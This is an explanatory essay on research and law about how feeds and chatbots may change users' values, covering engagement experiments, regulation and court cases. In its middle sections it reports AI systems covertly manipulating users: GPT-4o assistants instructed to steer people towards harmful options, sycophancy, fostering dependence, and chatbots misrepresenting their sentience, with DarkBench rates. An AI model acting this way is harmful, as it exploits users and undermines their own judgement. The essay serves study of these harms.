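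That asymmetry could help to explain the null result at Meta. It also shows how an effect can outlast its cause, since people continue to see content from the accounts they followed. But party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly in either direction, and opinions about current events can shift while deeper commitments stay the same.

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change how prominently posts hostile to political opponents appeared on X during the 2024 campaign. Over ten days, seeing more or fewer of these posts changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that which posts people see affects their attitudes in the short term.

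All three experiments varied the content people saw, and none tested whether reward learning changed their attitudes. People used X more with the algorithmic feed, which is consistent with a more rewarding product, but their opinions could have shifted because they read more conservative posts and found some of them convincing.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Sabour and colleagues tested persuasion more directly and found larger effects over a much shorter period. Each of their 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have a low initial price but require a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant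 for at least ten turns.

The assistants were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral one had to help the participant. The manipulative ones had a hidden target among the harmful options and were told they would earn 100 points for steering the participant to it, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. They also received the participant's scores on a personality test.

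| Participants who switched to a harmful option | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative assistant | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative assistant with a list of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent with the simple manipulative one. The difference between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures.

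Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. However, 28.9 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had the list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one, compared with nobody in the neutral group. The influence was therefore covert for many participants, though some noticed it.

Sabour and colleagues took the final ratings straight after the conversation and didn't follow up with participants. The participants were judging unfamiliar, unbranded products and other people's imagined problems, so they had few existing preferences and nothing to lose. The assistants used pleasant emotion to persuade them, and the one with the list of tactics used "pleasure induction" in 45.8 per cent of its replies about emotional problems. The experiment shows that a chatbot can talk people into poor choices, but it wasn't designed to detect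 reward learning, in which people are trained to want something.

### Value judgements in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs of such influence outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Other versions of Claude rated the conversations so that nobody had to read private exchanges.

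Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

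In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, the chatbot often judged people it knew only from the user's account, for instance by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and seldom disputed them. This resembles deference to an adviser more than craving, though the agreement itself may be rewarding.

The team also searched for signs that distortion had occurred. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a message the chatbot had written and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The team detected no cases of distorted value judgements in the week's sample.

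That null result is weak evidence that people's values were unaffected. The method relied mainly on users recognising a problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, but someone whose values had changed might not see a problem. Some cases do seem to have appeared in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because the team reports that conversations with signs of distorted value judgements received fewer positive ratings than average.

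By contrast, users gave conversations with only the potential for distortion more positive ratings than average, so training on ratings could encourage such conversations, much as it can encourage sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues then tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. The 360 prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that Anthropic's training signal was closer to neutral than users' ratings were.

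The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next. It can identify exchanges in which a chatbot might have replaced a user's judgement, but it can't show whether the user judged differently a month later or whether reward played any part.

### Stable values and slow change

A sceptic can argue from these studies that values are hard to change. Political attitudes didn't change after three months without a ranked feed, and the shifts on X didn't extend to party identification. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined American surveys that interviewed the same people three times over four years. On most questions, people's answers fluctuated around a settled position, with little lasting change. If wars, elections and new jobs rarely change an adult's outlook, it would be hard for a feed to do so.

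People also adapt to attempts to influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe users who click on sensational headlines at first, then grow disillusioned and trust the recommendations less. YouTube explored systems that optimize over a longer period partly to reduce clickbait. Similarly, someone who regrets a message a chatbot wrote for her may write the next one herself.

The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* replies that harm accumulates over many interactions and that average effects can hide serious harm to a vulnerable few. The policy report overstates the case when it calls a small average effect a "mathematical inevitability" whether or not serious harm is occurring. Common enough harm would change the average, and a small average effect would also result from there being little harm. The report's individual cases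 mostly concern mental health and delusions, and few are relevant to changed values.

The argument about time is stronger. Suppose a feed shifts some value by 0.01 standard deviations a month. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift after three months, an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group. What happens after that depends on whether the shift fades. If a fraction f of the accumulated shift s fades each month, then

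s ← (1 − f)s + 0.01

and the invented numbers develop as follows.

| Time | Shift if nothing fades | Shift if a tenth fades each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A three-month study couldn't distinguish these two cases. After five years, the shift would be large in one but small and no longer growing in the other. The sceptic's argument in effect depends on fast fading, and the reply depends on slow fading. The accounts that people on X continued to follow suggest that some effects fade slowly, while growing distrust of clickbait suggests that others reverse.

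Researchers could estimate how quickly changes fade without waiting five years by returning all participants to the same feed at the end of an experiment and surveying them again after three, six and twelve months. The surveys would need to ask what people consider worth doing with their time, as well as their opinions on current issues. They would also need to ask those who had changed whether they approved of the change.

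## Design, measurement and law as protections

Companies and regulators can act without knowing how quickly changed values fade, because breaking any earlier link in the chain would be enough. Nobody can redesign the first link, people's shared responses to reward, but age limits can keep some people away from products that use them. Szalavitz (2026), in *Having struggled with addiction, I’m staying away from AI chatbots*, reports that Britain joined Australia in June in declaring a ban on a range of social media platforms for under-16s. Other measures withhold the signals a machine uses to find what holds people's attention, change how the machine is rewarded for holding it, or interrupt use before repetition builds a lasting pull.

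### Changing signals and objectives

Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its main ranking target from clicks to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues describe two compatible explanations. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time may have been a better sign that viewers found a video worthwhile. The other is that watch time leads more directly to advertising revenue. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people watch but later don't value.

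The European Commission now wants TikTok to ignore viewing time and rely more on what users say they want. These are among the changes it suggested in November, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's wish to see less of something. For example, if pressing "not interested" took 1 point off similar videos but a long predicted viewing time added 3, TikTok would keep showing them.

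A feed that could not use viewing time would be less able to predict what holds the attention of people who never like or comment. But likes, shares and return visits would still provide some of the same information, and the company would still earn more from longer sessions.

A stronger measure is to rank posts by what users say they want to see. In the Twitter experiment this produced a less angry feed, but the researchers didn't measure how long people would have used it. It would probably reduce engagement enough to matter to a company. In simulations, penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences reduced engagement by 14 to 30 per cent, and Facebook and Instagram users who moved to chronological feeds spent much less time on those platforms.

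Companies can more easily accept long-term measures like Netflix's because these often count engagement, such as return visits. The measures therefore offer little protection against a product that people keep returning to but regret using. Asking users the next day whether their time was well spent would come closer to measuring what they endorse. But most people ignore surveys, so a model would have to predict the missing answers, and the ranker would then learn to raise those predictions.

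### Re-ranking with language models

A language model can apply instructions that are hard to express as a formula. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used the YouTube viewing records of 128 American adults. Automated accounts replayed the records and collected the 30 videos YouTube suggested after each one. Three language models then reordered the suggestions in 9,848 short viewing sessions heavy in politics and social issues.

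When the models were instructed only to match a person's recent viewing, they ordered videos in a way that was more relevant than YouTube's order but ideologically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such material before. A second instruction, to broaden the range of topics and views and demote such videos, substantially reduced exposure to them with all three models. The results were less relevant than under the first instruction but still more relevant than YouTube's order.

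Relevance here meant that the videos near the top of the list were similar to the one the person watched next. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study can't show how much they would reduce viewing time. The labels were imperfect, and human judgements supported only 62 per cent of those that flagged a video as conspiratorial or extreme. The instruction concerned politics, and one like "Show me fewer videos that keep me up" would be harder to follow, because what keeps one person awake may bore another.

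Users could run such a model themselves, with their own instructions, but only if the software they use permitted it. Gamba and colleagues describe how Google redesigned the interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. The new interface limited how many filtering rules an extension could use and stopped extensions from inspecting and cancelling requests as they happened, although Google did not ban any ad blockers. Google cited security and performance. Firefox kept the older interface, so people who wanted the full tools had to change browsers. Users can do even less to alter a feed inside a phone app.

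### Limits, breaks and stopping points

Interface changes try to stop sessions from running on without changing the system's objective. In the screen-time experiment, self-imposed limits reduced phone use by 16 per cent, and most of them couldn't be overridden immediately. Platforms' own tools tend to be weaker. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, and that the tools don't meaningfully reduce use. It also finds that parental controls work only for parents with enough skill and time.

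The Commission proposes that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and add effective screen-time breaks. Changing a default can have a large effect if people rarely change their settings, and it still lets anyone who wants the endless feed turn it back on. The size of the benefit will be uncertain until an experiment compares a feed that ends with one that doesn't.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of posts by people who felt addicted, argues that chatbots also lack natural cues to stop, because they offer limitless topics and constant validation. Dialogue limits can also serve the seller. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives them as an example of how companion platforms are finding ways to make money from interaction. If users can pay to continue, the limit interrupts them when they most want the next reply.

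### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

A large Chinese video platform tried a gentler interruption in 2022, with results described by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to a treatment group and gave the reminders a better chance of appearing in their feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. The ranking score for a reminder became

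score = f(user, video, context) + b

where f is the ordinary prediction and b is a fixed bonus that the platform kept secret. Once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, the bonus ended for that user. The control group received the ordinary ranking.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. In the treatment group, 18.5 per cent of people had received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the campaign affected only people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, the whole increase came from about 16 per cent of the treatment group, and their late-night use nearly doubled.

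The increase outlasted the campaign. These figures come from weekly data, so they differ slightly from the daily results.

| Period | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | +0.8 to 1.0% | +3.6 to 6.9% |
| Week 8 afterwards | No clear effect | +3.6% |

Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Since these users rarely saw such videos, the system got little evidence that they liked them and kept recommending few of them. When people watched the campaign's reminders, the system got that evidence, updated its estimate of their tastes and chose better videos afterwards.

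Several results fit this account. After the campaign, the feed shifted most towards types of video that fans of celebrity content already tended to receive. People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Live-stream viewing, which the video ranking doesn't control, and the behaviour of people who never opened the app at night both stayed the same.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the increase. Only the reminders were randomly assigned, and the researchers inferred what the algorithm had learned from what happened afterwards. Over the following eight weeks, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by 0.58 per cent and gaming videos' share by 3.89 per cent, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrity videos. People may also watch different things at night, so staying up later could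 have changed the mix. The effect on celebrity recommendations looked largest among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

A platform could test the explanation by showing the reminders to two groups and keeping one group's responses out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the other group, the algorithm's learning would be the cause, and excluding such responses might also be the remedy.

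The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, and some users may have been pleased with their better-matched feeds. But it shows that a well-meant message can fail when it is delivered by a system that gains from longer viewing. The campaign might have looked successful in a trial that counted only how many people watched the reminders to the end.

### Tests for manipulative chatbots

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had already published *DarkBench*, a test for "dark patterns", designs that push users towards something they didn't intend. Its 660 prompts were written to provoke six kinds of behaviour. The team gave each prompt once to 14 models. Three of those models then judged all the answers: Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two newest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

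| Behaviour | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
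| Brand bias | Favouring its own company's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48 per cent, and individual models ranged from 30 to 61 per cent. The team wrote the prompts to elicit bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often ordinary answers are manipulative. The comparison between models is more useful, though the models are old and the team couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their products. The judges may also have favoured their own makers' models, since Gemini rated brand bias in its own family more leniently than the other two judges did. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but a high score doesn't prove intent, because a model could pick up the same bias from its training data without anyone planning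 it.

A single chatbot answer also shows little about influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a better design, in which people work with a chatbot over 15 turns on a task such as planning a trip. At five points in each task, the chatbot tries to steer them, and they then make a choice that shows whether it worked. Neutral choices in between make the manipulation less obvious. This design measures an effect on people rather than detecting suspicious phrases, but it covers only one sitting.

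Answers that look harmless one at a time can have effects that build slowly. "I'm always here for you" is kind to read once, but after 200 evenings it may be why someone stopped ringing her sister. A judge who sees only one of those answers would see no problem. Some behaviour also appears only with particular users. The therapist chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in 2 per cent of simulated users looked normal on standard tests, which included no user history showing vulnerability.

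Long records can reveal patterns that short tests miss. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations, including some from users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. These messages didn't necessarily prolong the conversations, because people who are already absorbed may invite them. A company could test whether they do by reducing them for randomly chosen users and tracking use for several months.

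### What outside researchers would need

To study a feed, outside researchers would need to know which items each person was shown, including those they skipped, and how the system scored each item. They would also need the dates of changes to the model and the records of randomized trials, including results for people who later left. Luo and colleagues could trace the sleep campaign's effects because the platform gave them separate counts of videos recommended and videos watched. For chatbots, researchers would need consenting users' full histories, including what the system stored about them and which version produced each reply.

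The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Progress has been slow even on access to public data, which is simpler to provide. ČT24 reports that in October 2025 the European Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok on this issue. Public posts can't show what a feed showed a particular viewer, and past data can't replace an experiment that varies the ranking. Researchers would also have to run their own surveys about what people value.

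### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning the influence at issue. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A regulator has to show more than the technique:

- the system had the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision
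- the person took a decision that she would not otherwise have taken
- the result caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but doesn't mention loneliness. It requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

The word "effect" means that a company can break the rule without setting out to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intended and may build up over time. Even so, the first ban would be hard to apply to a feed that learned from clicks to favour long video series. Its maker could argue that the technique wasn't purposeful. An extra half-hour of viewing each night also involves hundreds of swipes, and none of them is obviously the decision that the viewer wouldn't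 otherwise have taken.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore act against a platform for a poor assessment without identifying anyone who was harmed. These duties apply even when a risk is unintended or its effects are gradual.

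The Commission has used these duties three times against the design of feeds. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes its preliminary February finding that TikTok's endless supply of videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of 6 November concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows users who are interested in sadness or body image more of the same. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. A final decision against a company could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

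The scientific case is less settled than the announcements suggest. "Autopilot" implies habit, but experimenters have found habits difficult to produce in people, and few studies of feeds have tested for them properly. On rabbit holes, Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites Amnesty International research in which TikTok's feed drew children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. But Ghasemian and colleagues cite recent audits of YouTube that found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing. These results concern different platforms and topics, so both could be right.

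Lawyers also disagree about how much the Act covers. It doesn't define addiction, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the action against Meta contestable. Dittmer wants binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Fixed rules would be easier to enforce, although a company could comply with a ban on infinite scroll and still train its ranker on viewing time.

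### Rules for companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Szalavitz reports that they bar companies from offering virtual companions to minors. A regulator can check compliance with that ban without showing how a companion affected anyone. The draft published in December 2025 also proposed barring providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Because such a rule depends on the provider's purpose, it would catch a company whose plans mention dependence more easily than one whose chatbot learned from user ratings to encourage it.

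American states have mostly required disclosures and safety procedures. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that they aren't talking to a human. The services must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

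An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that clause. Compliance with the remaining requirement, a reminder, is easy to prove because the reminder either appeared or didn't. However, someone who has six half-hour conversations a day may never see one. A reminder also doesn't change the chatbot's incentive to agree with the user.

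### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. To prove negligence, she had to show that the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. She didn't have to show that they planned to harm anyone or that their failure was the only cause.

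In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields companies from liability for what their users publish, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than on the videos and posts. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of the content. She refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

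Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* reports that YouTube followed within a week. The separation of design from content can be challenged, because infinite scroll would not keep people watching if every video were dull. A recommender is even harder to classify, because it is designed to choose content.

The outcome also matters for related lawsuits, of which Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 in California's state courts and another 2,400 that have been combined in federal court. But a jury's decision about one woman can't establish how often such harm occurs. Meta says teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

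### Why slow influence is hard to prove

A court has an advantage over a three-month experiment because it can look back over ten years of someone's life. But it still has to decide how that person would have turned out without the product, when their friends, family and other apps also changed over those years. If a feed shifts everyone slightly, perhaps nobody can show an injury large enough to sue over.

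Evidence of fault may be just as scarce. A company's records might show hundreds of small updates, each of which raised viewing by a few hundredths of a per cent and looked harmless. A company that never tests whether its system changes users' preferences can say it knew of no changes. The Digital Services Act removes part of that advantage by requiring companies to assess risks, so failing to assess them can itself be a breach.

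These laws are least suited to cases where a system changes what a person values, because they mostly address significant harm, health or missing safeguards. A person who has come to approve of spending her evenings with a chatbot may have no symptoms and no complaint to bring to court, even though she might have objected before her values changed.

### Objections from autonomy and free expression

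Many people would object to closing this gap in the law. An adult who enjoys an endless feed hasn't asked a regulator to decide how she spends her evening, and a state with the power to protect people's "true" values could use that power against views it dislikes. This objection is strongest against bans for adults. Szalavitz suggests prohibiting chatbots that cross contexts, such as a therapy bot that turns romantic, and restricting a maths tutor to maths. Banning romantic therapy bots would stop an obvious abuse, but restricting the tutor would also prevent ordinary conversation, such as a pupil explaining why she hadn't slept.

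Defaults, effective limits and a choice of ranking are easier to defend because they let people act on wishes they already have. These measures aren't neutral, since somebody picks the default, but platforms already pick defaults that suit themselves.

Meta argues that the Los Angeles case tries to get around the First Amendment as well as Section 230. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also protected. A company that says its algorithm only gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker claim that its feed is expression.

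In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. The case concerned the death of a 14-year-old boy. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in 2026, so it won't produce a final ruling on the question.

Users also have an interest in expression. A rule against "manipulative" posts or replies could remove persuasive arguments along with dishonest ones. Rules about autoplay or viewing-time signals carry less of that risk because they apply regardless of a video's content. The Commission's action on rabbit holes is riskier because it singles out videos about sadness and body image, and some of the people who make and watch those videos are looking for help.
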